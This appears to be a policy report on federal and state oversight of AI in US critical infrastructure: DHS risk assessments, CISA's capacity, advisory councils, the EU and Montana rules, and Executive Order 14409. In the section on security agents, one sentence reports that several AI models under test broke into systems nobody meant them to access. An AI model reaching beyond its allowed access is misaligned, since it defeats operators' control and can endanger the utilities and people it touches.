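Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023, gave each lead agency 90 days to assess how AI could endanger its sector and how to reduce the risks, and required it to repeat the assessment every year. The order didn't require operators to answer questions. Agencies relied on published literature and whatever companies chose to tell them, and most told GAO that data on AI uses and risks were scarce.

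The agencies finished the first round in January 2024. They identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI and reported that their sectors had adopted AI mainly for work that was already partly automated.

GAO examined all 17 assessments, which came from nine agencies and covered the 16 sectors and the elections subsector. It compared them with six activities it had drawn from federal guidance on risk and checked with experts.

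| Activity | Result among the 17 assessments |
|---|---|
| Explain the method | 15 fully, 2 partly |
| Identify uses of AI | All fully |
| Identify the risks, including threats, weak points, likelihood and impact | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of each risk | None fully |
| Identify remedies | 16 fully, 1 not at all |
| Match remedies to risks | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

The agencies listed uses and remedies well but did little to connect them. Only one assessment estimated how likely its risks were. Suppose an agency rates both poisoned training data and drift as severe. If drift is 50 times as likely, operators should probably spend money on monitoring before guarding training data, but the assessment gives them no way to know. One of the real assessments referred to multiple strategies for keeping networks reliable without identifying any of them.

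CISA officials had a decent excuse, because the technology was too new to provide much history for estimating likelihoods. A made-up percentage can be worse than none if readers take it seriously. But an agency can still rank risks from rare to frequent and give its reasons, so that people who know the sector can challenge the ranking. GAO mainly checked whether each assessment had the necessary parts, so an agency could have met all six criteria with poor guesses. GAO also withheld the names of the sectors because the information might be sensitive, so a water utility can't find out how well the EPA did.

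DHS is largely to blame because its first template for the assessments left out likelihood, level of risk and how remedies matched risks, and most agencies followed it. In August 2024, CISA issued a better template, in which it asked agencies to match remedies to uses and to include percentages or rankings, but GAO found the new template still didn't fully address likelihood.

GAO made one recommendation, that DHS quickly fix the guidance and share it with every lead agency. DHS agreed and promised new guidance by March 31, 2025. In February 2026, GAO still listed the recommendation as open, with a new estimated completion date of March 31, 2027. DHS attributed the delay to the pause in carrying out Biden's memorandum.

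By then the assessments had lost their legal basis, because President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, nine days before the second round was due. Agencies no longer had to finish that round or start a third. The revocation also ended the order's instruction that White House officials coordinate steps toward making DHS's April 2024 guidelines for operators mandatory, in whole or in part. Developers of the most powerful models no longer had to report their safety tests to the Commerce Department under the order.

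The guidelines remain as advice. The 2021 law still requires lead agencies to assess risks to their sectors, and they can include AI in those assessments. A better template would help them do this well. But the law doesn't mention AI or set a yearly deadline, so an agency that is short of staff can easily leave AI out.

### A smaller CISA

An agency that can only advise needs a lot of people, because it has to persuade operators one at a time. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that nearly 1,000 employees, about a third of the workforce, have left CISA since Trump took office. Some resigned and the agency fired others. Nick Andersen, the acting director, has made plans to hire 300 people. In August 2026, several House Democrats asked GAO to investigate how the losses had affected CISA's work, including how the agency had replaced the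 knowledge of those who left.

Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that CISA carries out the lead agency's duties for nine sectors. He said the agency had reported that 40 percent of the jobs in its key mission areas were vacant, and that the division that deals with operators had reportedly lost as much as 95 percent of its staff. The president's budget proposed to cut another $707 million. Montgomery opposes the cuts, while CISA officials maintain that they can still do their job. Congress may reject the proposal, as it did when the administration proposed a large cut the year before.

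CISA's problems predate these cuts, as Montgomery acknowledges. The national infrastructure protection plan dates from 2013. CISA's latest public plan for the communications sector is from 2015, before today's language models existed. The agency gave GAO a new communications plan in September 2025 but doesn't appear to have put it online.

On October 26, 2026, CISA published a ten-page strategy that begins with a review of its own services. *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years* (Starks, 2026) reports that the agency will start the review within 60 days, make changes over the following 180 and report on its progress after a year. The goals include protecting operational technology (OT) and assessing emerging technologies, though the strategy mostly reaffirms what CISA already does. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta,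 2026) describes the agency as still rebuilding. On this schedule, CISA could still be changing its services in June 2027, so a small utility that buys an AI system this winter may get little help from it.

### Would it help to make AI a sector?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants AI designated as the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector, worries that one attack on a widely used model could spread through several sectors at once. Johnson reports that designation would give AI companies access to federal help, much of it free, including threat intelligence, security software and assistance after an attack. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the proposal, thinks CISA should take the lead because it already coordinates across the government.

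The 2021 law has DHS periodically review the list of sectors and recommend changes to the president, but a sector may not be added even when the case for it is good. Montgomery notes that CISA acknowledged in 2021 that space systems should be a sector, and that the Biden administration didn't act on it. Matt Hayden, the former DHS official, predicts a turf war over who would lead on AI, since the Commerce and Treasury departments have also become prominent in the field.

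Designation would not require anything of operators. Montgomery makes this point in favor of designating space, saying that designation is "not about regulating the industry". Designating AI likewise wouldn't require a developer to test its model or a waterworks to test the one it bought.

The best reason to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector may be that the lead agency would have to assess the sector's risks. It might then learn which utilities depend on the same model, which no single utility can see. But CISA is short of staff, so a new sector could compete with town waterworks for the same experts. Waterworks need free security help much more than AI developers do, since the developers are among the richest companies in the world.

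### The case for a legal duty of assurance

Since neither advice nor designation can make an operator produce evidence, some people would like the law to do it. Under a duty of assurance, an operator would need checkable evidence of safety before relying on an AI system for anything that could injure people. The argument for such a duty has five premises:

1. An AI failure in infrastructure can seriously harm people who had no say in its use.
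2. Operators bear only part of that harm, so some will gather too little evidence if the choice is theirs.
3. Existing law doesn't already make them gather it.
4. They can get useful evidence at a cost they can bear.
5. A legal duty would produce that evidence and not just paperwork.

AI failures can harm bystanders when the AI controls equipment or people rely heavily on its advice. This risk supports placing a duty on operators for those uses, but not for all AI.

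Operators might gather too little evidence because an accident can cost their customers far more than it costs them. Suppose a bad chlorine controller has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing an accident that costs the utility $2 million and its customers $40 million. Testing and safeguards would halve that chance and cost $100,000 a year. They would save the utility and its customers an average of $210,000 a year in total, which makes them worth the cost, but only $10,000 of that would go to the utility, so it has no financial reason to pay for them.

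Lawsuits and insurance can already deal with this when the operator can afford the damages and a court will award them. If the utility had to compensate its customers in full, it would keep all $210,000 of the savings and would pay for the tests. But a small town may not have $40 million, and the law often limits suits against public bodies. A manager who expects to stay for five years also has a 95 percent chance of leaving before any accident happens.

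The gap in existing law varies by sector. The FAA already requires evidence before an aircraft flies, and railroads have to justify new signal systems. In those sectors, a second requirement to produce evidence would mostly add paperwork. A water utility, by contrast, has to meet limits on chlorine but doesn't have to show in advance that its AI will keep chlorine within those limits. A sensible law would therefore accept evidence that an operator has already produced for its regulator.

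The premise about cost is hardest to defend for small operators. A town with one part-time plant operator couldn't write the kind of assurance case described earlier for load shedding, but it might not need to. If the pump can't deliver a harmful dose and an independent alarm warns when the dose is low, the case could be a few pages about the pump and the alarm. The vendor could also write most of the case once for all its customers, and each town would then confirm that its own equipment matches.

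The Nimrod inquiry found that safety evidence becomes mere paperwork when nobody reads it. If a tenth of the country's 49,500 community water systems let AI control equipment, and the annual review of each safety case took three working days, the reviews would require about 14,850 days of work a year, or about 67 full-time staff. CISA does not have that many people to spare. If those utilities all bought from 20 vendors, a much smaller team could study 20 cases closely and visit a sample of towns, but Congress would have to authorize and fund this work.

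Some critics object to any such requirements because they could keep useful AI out of service. If an AI system would find dangerous gas leaks sooner, delaying it for a year of paperwork could lead to deaths. This is a good reason to exempt a system that only adds a warning to existing checks, but a weaker reason to exempt a system that replaces them.

Across the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, the argument supports requiring operators to provide evidence only for AI whose failure could injure people, and only where no regulator already asks for that evidence and someone competent will read it.

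### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a duty of this kind. Its list of "high-risk" systems includes AI intended as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The supplier has most of the duties. It must manage risks, use suitable data, document the design, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The operator must follow the supplier's instructions and assign trained people to oversee the system. Suppliers that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide sales.

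These rules were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect six days earlier, postponed them for infrastructure until December 2, 2027. According to its preamble, compliance had become more of a burden than lawmakers expected because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up the bodies that would apply the rules. A U.S. requirement that took effect before its standards were ready would probably have the same problem.

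The amendments also narrowed the definition of "safety component". According to the European Union's official text, lawmakers thought the old definition was unclear and might cover too much. AI that a company uses only for purposes such as convenience or better performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

In a waterworks, an AI system that warns of dangerous pressure is a safety component because its purpose is to protect people, while one that schedules office cleaning is not. A system that controls chlorine dosing is harder to classify. Its vendor may sell it as a way to save chemicals, which sounds like better performance, but the new definition probably includes it because a failure could make people ill. The vendor could still cite Recital 55, an explanatory note in the original act, which describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure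 but aren't necessary for it to function. A waterworks can't function without setting a chlorine dose, so the controller might not fit that description. Excluding it would be odd, though, because the rules would then cover the pressure alarm but not a controller that can cause an emergency.

Draft guidelines from the European Commission give a simple example, an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing center. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, calls the category "a narrow gateway" because a system must meet several conditions at once.

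Two other features weaken the European rules as a duty of assurance. First, suppliers assess their own infrastructure systems and can sell them without outside approval, though authorities can later demand the documents and check the evidence. Second, systems already in use on December 2, 2027, are exempt until their design changes significantly. This gives vendors a reason to sell before that date and then put off improvements that might count as significant. Suppliers and operators of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, which may bring in many publicly owned utilities.

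### Montana's risk policy

Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) is much shorter and mainly protects people's freedom to own and use computers and AI from state and local restrictions. One section applies when an AI system controls critical infrastructure "in whole or in part". It requires the operator to write a "reasonable" risk management policy that considers NIST's framework or another recognized one.

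| | European Union | Montana |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duty | The supplier | The operator |
| When | Before the system goes on sale or into use | After the operator deploys it |
| What they must produce | Documents, logs, risk controls and a means of human oversight | A risk management policy |
| Who checks | The supplier, then possibly the authorities | The act names nobody |
| Penalty | Large fines | None in the act |
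| Start | December 2027 | 2025 |

A Montana waterworks can connect an AI system to its pumps before it starts writing the required policy. It doesn't have to test the system, send the policy to anyone or follow it. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts as the policy, which sensibly avoids duplication but adds nothing where there are no federal requirements.

The definitions may exclude many systems anyway. The section applies only to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a term the act never defines. The act also exempts software that gives recommendations in ordinary language if its terms of use forbid unlawful content. This exemption could cover a chatbot that advises plant operators, even if it tells one to open the wrong valve.

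The Montana Legislature's original bill would have required operators to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time, and to test each year a plan for running the facility without it. Lawmakers removed the shutdown requirement before passing the bill, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. The final act also omits the yearly test.

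The deleted text would have suited small operators better than its replacement. A part-time plant operator may struggle to write a policy based on NIST's framework, and an inspector who reads the policy learns little about the plant. The inspector could instead ask the operator to switch off the AI and run the pumps by hand, and would know within an afternoon whether the town could run them that way.

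## Homeland Security's advisory councils

DHS can't require a waterworks to test its AI system, but it can bring operators, software companies and federal officials together to agree on what each should do. It has run councils for this purpose since 2006. In March 2025 it closed both its new AI board and the much older system of industry councils, and it has since begun to rebuild only the council system.

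### Advice under section 871

Section 871 of the Homeland Security Act lets the Secretary of Homeland Security create advisory committees, which DHS may also call councils or boards. A committee can study a problem and recommend a solution, but it can't give orders or write rules. It expires after two years unless the Secretary extends it, and the Secretary can do so any number of times.

Most federal advisory committees must follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), a 1972 law. According to a notice from the General Services Administration, which oversees these committees, the law helps keep Congress and the public informed about the committees' purpose, membership, activities and cost. Section 871 of the Homeland Security Act lets the Secretary exempt a DHS committee from FACA.

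| | Committee under FACA | Exempt DHS committee |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Public notice and a charter | Public notice of its purpose and membership |
| Members | A fair balance of viewpoints | Chosen by the Secretary, with no balance required by law |
| Meetings | Usually open, with 15 days' notice | Private, and at short notice if necessary |
| Minutes and papers | Open to the public | No duty to publish them |
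| Freedom-of-information requests | Allowed | Allowed |

Anyone can ask DHS for the records it holds on an exempt committee, as the last row shows. People often overlook this, according to CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, an opinion article by a former CISA official. DHS can still withhold trade secrets and some security information, so a reporter who asks for the minutes of a meeting on pump controllers might get a list of attendees and several redacted pages.

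FACA mainly concerns advice from groups. One utility can call CISA about a faulty controller without triggering it. But if 20 utilities meet CISA regularly and agree on joint recommendations, a court might decide they are an advisory committee. If they had no exemption and hadn't followed FACA, someone could sue for access to their papers. Companies care so much about the exemption because it removes that risk.

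A council can discuss sensitive subjects without a full exemption from FACA, because the act lets officials close all or part of a meeting for certain reasons, such as protecting classified information. CISA's Cybersecurity Advisory Committee, for example, operates under FACA (CISA, 2023). A full exemption is easier to justify for a council that may have to discuss an attack on short notice than for a board that writes general advice over several months.

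### The AI Safety and Security Board

Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, required the Secretary of Homeland Security to set up a board on AI in critical infrastructure. DHS set out the board's terms in an April notice, *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024). The board could have up to 35 members, plus the Secretary, who would chair it but not vote. Members would serve two-year terms with "solely advisory" duties, and the Secretary could remove them at any time. The Secretary exempted the board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) because of "the sensitive nature of the subject matter".

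Alejandro Mayorkas, Biden's Secretary of Homeland Security, named the first 22 members.

| Background | Members |
|---|---|
| Technology companies (10) | The heads of Adobe, Alphabet, Amazon Web Services, AMD, Anthropic, Cisco, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI |
| Other companies (3) | The heads of Delta Air Lines, Northrop Grumman and Occidental Petroleum |
| Government (3) | The governor of Maryland, the mayor of Seattle and the White House science adviser |
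| Universities and nonprofits (6) | Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, and people from the Brookings Institution, the Center for Democracy and Technology, Humane Intelligence and two civil rights groups |

Critics objected that companies selling AI would be advising the government on how to make it safe. Nearly half the members led technology companies, which could lose money if the board's advice resulted in strict rules. Mayorkas replied that the members understood the board wasn't there to develop their businesses. He had also deliberately left out social media companies.

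Critics could also cite the notice, under which every member served as a "representative", someone who speaks for an interest, and none as a special government employee. Federal conflict-of-interest law generally bars special government employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, but it doesn't cover representatives. The head of an AI company could therefore advise on rules for AI developers and keep all of his shares. This arrangement is normal on advisory committees and makes clear why the members are there, but it works only if other members represent the opposing interests. DHS promised "a balanced membership" in the notice, but because of the exemption, nobody could have used FACA to enforce that promise.

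A board on AI safety needs people who know how the models work, and the six members from universities and nonprofits could challenge the companies. The shortage of operators seems a more serious problem, because people who understood AI models greatly outnumbered those who would have to run a plant after a model failed. The first members included people from an airline and an oil company, but no one from an electric company, a hospital or a bank. The mayor of Seattle came closest to filling that gap, since the city owns its electric and water utilities.

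### Who should fix a bad forecast?

On November 14, 2024, DHS published the board's main product, the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*. The framework is voluntary. It divides the work among five groups and sorts their duties into five areas: securing the environment in which AI runs, designing models responsibly, managing data, deploying systems safely, and monitoring their performance and effects.

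The earlier example of drift illustrates this division. The power company's model didn't account for several new data centers, and one low forecast cost the company an extra $1.14 million for power. Suppose the company had bought the model from a vendor that runs it on a cloud provider's computers.

| Group | Main duties in the framework | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and computing providers | Vet suppliers, control access, protect data centers, watch for suspicious activity | Little to fix, because the computers worked |
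| AI developers | Build in security, test for failures and bias, support independent checks of riskier models | Should have tested how the model handles a sudden rise in demand |
| Operators | Deploy AI securely, be open about its use, monitor it and share the results with developers | Should have noticed the growing errors and told the vendor |
| Civil society, including universities | Do research and help develop standards | Could study how data centers affect forecasts |
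| Public sector | Protect the public through law and regulation, help in a crisis | Could require companies to report large errors |

The framework is clear that the power company should have noticed the problem first, because it should have been monitoring the forecasts. It is less clear about who had to prevent the error. The power company knew about the data centers, since it connected them to the grid, but only the vendor knew exactly what data the model had been trained on. Each can therefore argue that the other should have prevented the error, and the framework doesn't rank their duties.

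It also doesn't set a deadline for retraining the model or determine who pays the $1.14 million. The framework has no separate group for a vendor that builds its product on another developer's model, so the vendor and the developer may each expect the other to act.

A contract could settle most of this. For example, once the forecast has been off by more than 3 percent for three straight days, the power company might have 24 hours to tell the vendor and return to its older forecasting program. The vendor might then have two weeks to deliver a tested replacement, and pay part of the extra power costs if it was late. A lawyer could use the framework as a checklist when writing these terms. But the framework doesn't add to a small utility's bargaining power, which may be too weak to get the vendor to accept them.

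### How the board ended

The board lost its members before DHS abolished it. On January 20, 2025, the day President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Acting Secretary Benjamine Huffman ended all memberships on DHS advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major cyberattacks. A letter to the new Secretary, Kristi Noem, published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), acknowledged that presidents choose their own advisers but called dismissing the old ones without replacing them "brash and shortsighted".

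The revocation didn't abolish the board, because section 871 also authorized it. The board ended on March 7, 2025, when DHS closed eight advisory bodies at once, according to its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025). The notice cites a February executive order on shrinking the bureaucracy and says the closures were in the department's best interest, but it gives no reason specific to AI.

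The board lost its members less than ten weeks after the framework became public. No operator, developer or agency appears to have announced that it adopted the framework. Some companies may have copied parts of it into their policies without saying so, but DHS no longer has a board that could ask them.

### CIPAC and the sector councils

The March notice also closed the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which upset operators much more. DHS had created CIPAC in March 2006. It was more a legal framework that let many councils meet privately with the government than a single council.

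Each of the 16 sectors had a sector coordinating council for industry and a matching council of government agencies. CISA's *Charters and Membership* page also lists four cross-sector councils, including one for state, local, tribal and territorial governments. The industry councils largely chose their own members and ran themselves. Kelly Rae Murray, a former CISA official, explains in HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* that some consisted mostly of senior people from operators, while others included trade associations.

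Suppose three water utilities discovered that the same update to an AI product had switched off their low-chlorine alarms. They could describe the problem to the water council, which could meet with the EPA, CISA and the FBI. Together they might agree to warn every waterworks without naming the three utilities. The utilities could speak openly because the public wouldn't attend and no minutes would be published.

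The councils had weaknesses too. The former official who wrote for CyberScoop worked with them for more than a decade and recalls that membership could stagnate, newcomers faced barriers, and the quality of the advice varied. Having a separate council for each sector also makes it awkward to deal with a cloud provider whose failure would hit hospitals, pipelines and banks at once.

DHS had renewed CIPAC for two years in September 2024, but closed it 18 months before that term ended. Smart Cities Dive reports that the administration offered little explanation beyond vague statements that CIPAC wasn't flexible enough for current threats. The sector councils could still meet by themselves, but they had lost their legal protection for giving the government joint advice.

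The oil and natural gas industry stopped sharing its cybersecurity working group's findings with the government until DHS restored the legal protections, according to *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. Representatives of several other industries told reporters that their sectors had stopped discussing some sensitive subjects with officials.

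Other channels stayed open, including CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a program for working with companies on cyber threats, and centers at the Energy Department and the National Security Agency. This makes it hard to measure how much the closure weakened security, and nobody has publicly identified an attack that CIPAC would have stopped. But officials can't easily reconstruct a working group's findings from calls with individual companies.

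### The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure

Some of the largest operators responded by organizing themselves. *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (Geller, 2026) reports that nine companies launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure in February 2026, as some operators lost faith in the government's willingness and ability to help them. The alliance's biggest goal is to change how the country plans for a major cybersecurity crisis.

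The founders of the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure were AIG, JPMorgan Chase and Mastercard from finance; AT&T and Lumen from communications; and Berkshire Hathaway Energy, Consolidated Edison, Southern Company and Xcel Energy from the power industry. The alliance describes itself as the successor to a working group of executives from three sectors that had existed for more than a decade. In September it announced that it was expanding its membership and involving chief executives more closely.

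A private coalition doesn't need an exemption from FACA when its members meet without the government, so the nine companies could already discuss a cloud provider they all use. They can't provide classified intelligence or speak for operators outside the alliance. None of the founders was a water utility or a hospital, and a town with one part-time plant operator is unlikely to join a group built around chief executives. The alliance could reduce what large companies lose when a federal council closes, but it does much less for small ones.

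### ANCHOR-CI and its four types of council

DHS announced a replacement for CIPAC on July 1, 2026, almost 16 months after closing it. By then Markwayne Mullin had succeeded Noem as Secretary. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* cites a source who said Mullin sympathized with operators who felt abandoned. The new framework is called the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). It has no connection with the companies' own alliance.

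CISA manages the framework, which allows four types of council. The AI topics in the table are hypothetical.

| Type | Whom it brings together | What it might discuss about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sector | Operators in one sector, with a matching council of agencies | Faults that several water utilities have found in one chlorine-control product |
| Cross-sector | Operators from several sectors with a shared threat or dependence | A model that banks, hospitals and power companies all rely on |
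| Industry | Companies in an industry that serves several sectors | How makers of industrial controllers should announce AI updates |
| Regional | Operators and governments in one part of the country | A drill in which a city's power and water utilities lose their AI systems together |

The cross-sector councils would probably be the most useful for AI. A water council can discover that 30 waterworks use the same model, but it wouldn't know that the local hospital and power company use it too. A cross-sector council could find this out if its members were willing to name their suppliers, but as an advisory body it couldn't force them to.

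The regional councils reflect the administration's view that state and local governments should take more responsibility for security. Some operators worry that local governments aren't ready to respond to sophisticated hackers. Murray points out that a company with sites across the country is unlikely to have time for every regional council. She has a stake in the issue because her organization promotes cooperation across sectors, but a small company with one security specialist would have the same trouble with just two or three councils.

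### Who chooses the members

Industries picked their own representatives under CIPAC, but ANCHOR-CI gives the director of CISA the final say over members. The lead agencies can recommend members, and the director can also appoint or remove them. CISA must approve the councils, their leaders and their outside experts.

Letting CISA choose the members could make the councils faster and more useful. CISA could add the maker of a faulty controller within days, without waiting for an industry to agree. FDD also notes that in 2022 CISA's own advisory committee found large differences in how much the sectors could contribute to national work on risk. CISA could try to bring in the companies whose failure would do the most harm.

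The drawback is that members may become less frank. A power company that thinks CISA's advice on AI is wrong, or that CISA's staff cuts have left operators without help, may hesitate to say so in front of an agency that can remove it from the council. Murray makes a similar point, that the old councils' independence made them good places for candid discussion.

DHS requires each council to include members of different sizes and from different places, and the regional councils must include rural operators. But the councils, like the AI board, are exempt from FACA's rule on balance. FDD recommends that CISA publish clear eligibility requirements, let sectors nominate representatives and explain its decisions. These steps would cost little and make it harder to quietly remove a member for disagreeing.

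### Is the secrecy new, and did companies lose legal protection?

Press accounts of ANCHOR-CI disagree on two legal points that matter to a company deciding what to tell the government.

ANCHOR-CI restores CIPAC's exemption from public transparency laws. DHS's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2024) states that secretaries had exempted CIPAC from FACA "since its inception" in 2006. Like ANCHOR-CI's meetings, CIPAC's were closed to the public. CyberScoop's report on the announcement was therefore wrong to call the exemption a key difference between the two.

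The sources also disagree about liability. Smart Cities Dive reports that ANCHOR-CI lacks CIPAC's liability protections and quotes security officials from the health and water industries who are worried about this. FDD says that ANCHOR-CI preserves CIPAC's legal protections. The official notices support FDD. The 2024 notice on CIPAC mentions the exemption from FACA, which ANCHOR-CI also has, but no protection from lawsuits or regulators, and section 871 gives the Secretary no power to grant any.

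The industry officials may have been thinking of the practical benefit of privacy. If a utility admits in a closed meeting that its AI system nearly caused a tank to overflow, a customer's lawyer is less likely to hear about it. But the closed meeting doesn't give the utility immunity, so the customer can still sue if the tank overflows.

Liability protection comes from other laws. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits over sharing information about cyber threats. It was due to expire on September 30, 2025 (Federal News Network, *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships*, June 2025), and it lapsed for about six weeks that fall before Congress temporarily revived it. An older law protects certain security information that companies voluntarily give to DHS. Neither law was written for AI. The 2015 law would probably cover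 a description of how an attacker poisoned a model's training data, but probably not a report that a model had drifted by itself, because that involves no cyber threat.

Companies have a reasonable complaint that the ANCHOR-CI notice lacks detail. According to Murray, CIPAC's charter covered ethics, meeting procedures, membership lists and recordkeeping, but the notice omits much of this. She expects CISA to put it in later bylaws. Until then, a company can't easily tell who will keep notes of what it says or who may read them.

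Jennifer Lyn Walker of WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing center, is also concerned about ANCHOR-CI's two-year term. Section 871 sets that limit, but CIPAC operated under it for 19 years through repeated renewals. ANCHOR-CI needs its first renewal in mid-2028. A bigger risk is that a Secretary can close it any time before then, as Noem did with CIPAC. Congress could prevent this by writing the councils into law, which it never did for CIPAC.

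### No council on AI yet

ANCHOR-CI began with no approved councils. The old sector councils had to apply for certification under it, and CISA was still reviewing their applications in September, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (2026). The attacks on water systems that July therefore came too early for the framework to help much. No council appears to have met under it by early December.

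CISA also doesn't appear to have created or proposed a council on AI. The former official writing for CyberScoop only suggests AI threats as one of several subjects that a cross-sector council might take up. Geller (2026) reports in *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* that CISA's October strategy mentions AI only briefly.

Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, wants to move beyond the sectors. He told reporters in September that the information technology council had become "the 'everything council'", because officials kept encouraging companies as different as makers of industrial equipment and operators of undersea cables to join it. He would like smaller groups and has said that CISA's regional directors will be able to form local ones. An AI council could also become too broad, since almost every large company now uses AI. A narrower one, perhaps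 for operators that let AI control equipment, would be more likely to produce advice its members could use.

*How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* (Starks, 2026) reports that CISA has identified about 100 vital infrastructure companies for direct talks on improving their security. These talks don't need a council if each company speaks only for itself. They can help those companies, but a small waterworks is unlikely to be among them. If its AI system starts behaving strangely after a vendor update, the utility can call CISA or ask other utilities through WaterISAC, but it may still be waiting for a council where utilities and federal officials can work out together whether the update is at fault.

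## Coordination from the White House

Coordination means agencies agree on who does what. If a vendor's update makes chlorine controllers malfunction in several states, for example, one agency might phone the vendor while another warns the waterworks. Oversight means someone checks the work and can compel a change. An inspector might demand the vendor's test results and order the product switched off if they are bad. Agencies can coordinate well and still leave nobody responsible for checking the product. Since June 2026 the White House has added a lot of coordination but very little oversight of operators.

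### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, mainly to prepare for AI models that are very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), gives most of the work to the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects classified systems.

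| Task | Who leads | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defend civilian agencies' systems, and help states and operators get security tools | CISA | July 2 |
| Set up a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury, with the NSA and CISA | July 2 |
| Build a classified test of models' cyber abilities | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | August 1 |
| Design a voluntary system for early access to models | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | August 1 |

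The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose these partners together, and infrastructure companies are likely to be among them. An earlier draft of the executive order set the period at 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

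Developers can refuse to take part, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the system could miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, if the NSA's criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find problems. The order doesn't define a covered frontier model, so outsiders can't judge how many models the order covers.

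The government has shown that it can compel a developer by other means. In the same month, it forced Anthropic to take its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos models offline over security worries, then relented weeks later, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Companies will probably consider this when deciding whether to volunteer their next models.

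### A head start for some operators

Early access could help operators a great deal. Suppose a new model can find a serious flaw in a pump controller within an hour. If the manufacturer gets the model four weeks before the public does, it can find and fix the flaw before criminals can use the model.

The plants still have to install the fix. If a plant can update its controllers only during two evenly spaced maintenance shutdowns a year, there is about a 15 percent chance that one falls within those four weeks. The order doesn't guarantee four weeks, because it sets no minimum time between release to trusted partners and release to everyone else.

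Small operators are unlikely to be chosen as trusted partners, but the order directs CISA to help "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. This could be the most valuable part of the order for a town that can't afford a security specialist. But the town would also need someone to read the results and act on them, and the order provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service notes that agencies have to pay for the work out of existing budgets, and CISA would have to do its part with a much smaller staff than before.

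### AI that operators run themselves

The order mainly addresses one of the three risks in DHS's 2024 guidelines, attacks using AI. It may also help with some attacks on AI systems, since an AI product contains ordinary software whose flaws the clearinghouse could handle. It does almost nothing about the third risk, failures in design and implementation.

The NSA's test measures whether a model could help someone break into a computer. A program that sets chlorine doses would probably score close to zero, because it can't write code or search for passwords. It could still make a town ill, and the utility would learn nothing about that danger from the score. The Congressional Research Service describes a wider shift in federal policy from AI safety, under President Biden's revoked order, to AI security.

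A defender of the order could reply that it is about cybersecurity and that other agencies regulate the safety of services. This is a good answer for aircraft, which the FAA has to approve, but a weak one for water systems, where no regulator asks for evidence about the AI.

The order may add to the problem, because a security agent is also an AI system that the operator deploys. A small utility might accept a powerful agent to search its network for flaws. Even an ordinary security scan can crash an old industrial controller, and several models under test in 2026 broke into systems that nobody had meant them to access. The utility would want to keep the agent away from live pumps, but the order doesn't require this.

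Officials knew of this risk. In September, Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, who advises the president on cybersecurity, urged chief executives to monitor AI agents in critical infrastructure (Starks, 2026, *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*). The advice was sensible, but executives did not have to follow it.

### How a report moves through Gold Eagle

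The clearinghouse opened in mid-July under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury houses it, and CISA and the Defense Department help run it. Its main purpose is to handle the large number of reports from people who use AI to find software flaws. Many of these reports are duplicates, and some describe flaws that don't exist.

Suppose a researcher's AI model finds that a pump controller accepts commands without a password. The report would go through roughly these steps, based on officials' statements and Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*:

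1. The researcher submits the report, and Gold Eagle checks whether the flaw is real and whether anyone has already reported it.
2. If the report qualifies, it opens a case in VINCE, an online platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.
3. Analysts contact the controller's manufacturer privately, so that it can write a fix before the flaw becomes public. Engineers from industry and government help decide which flaws are most urgent.
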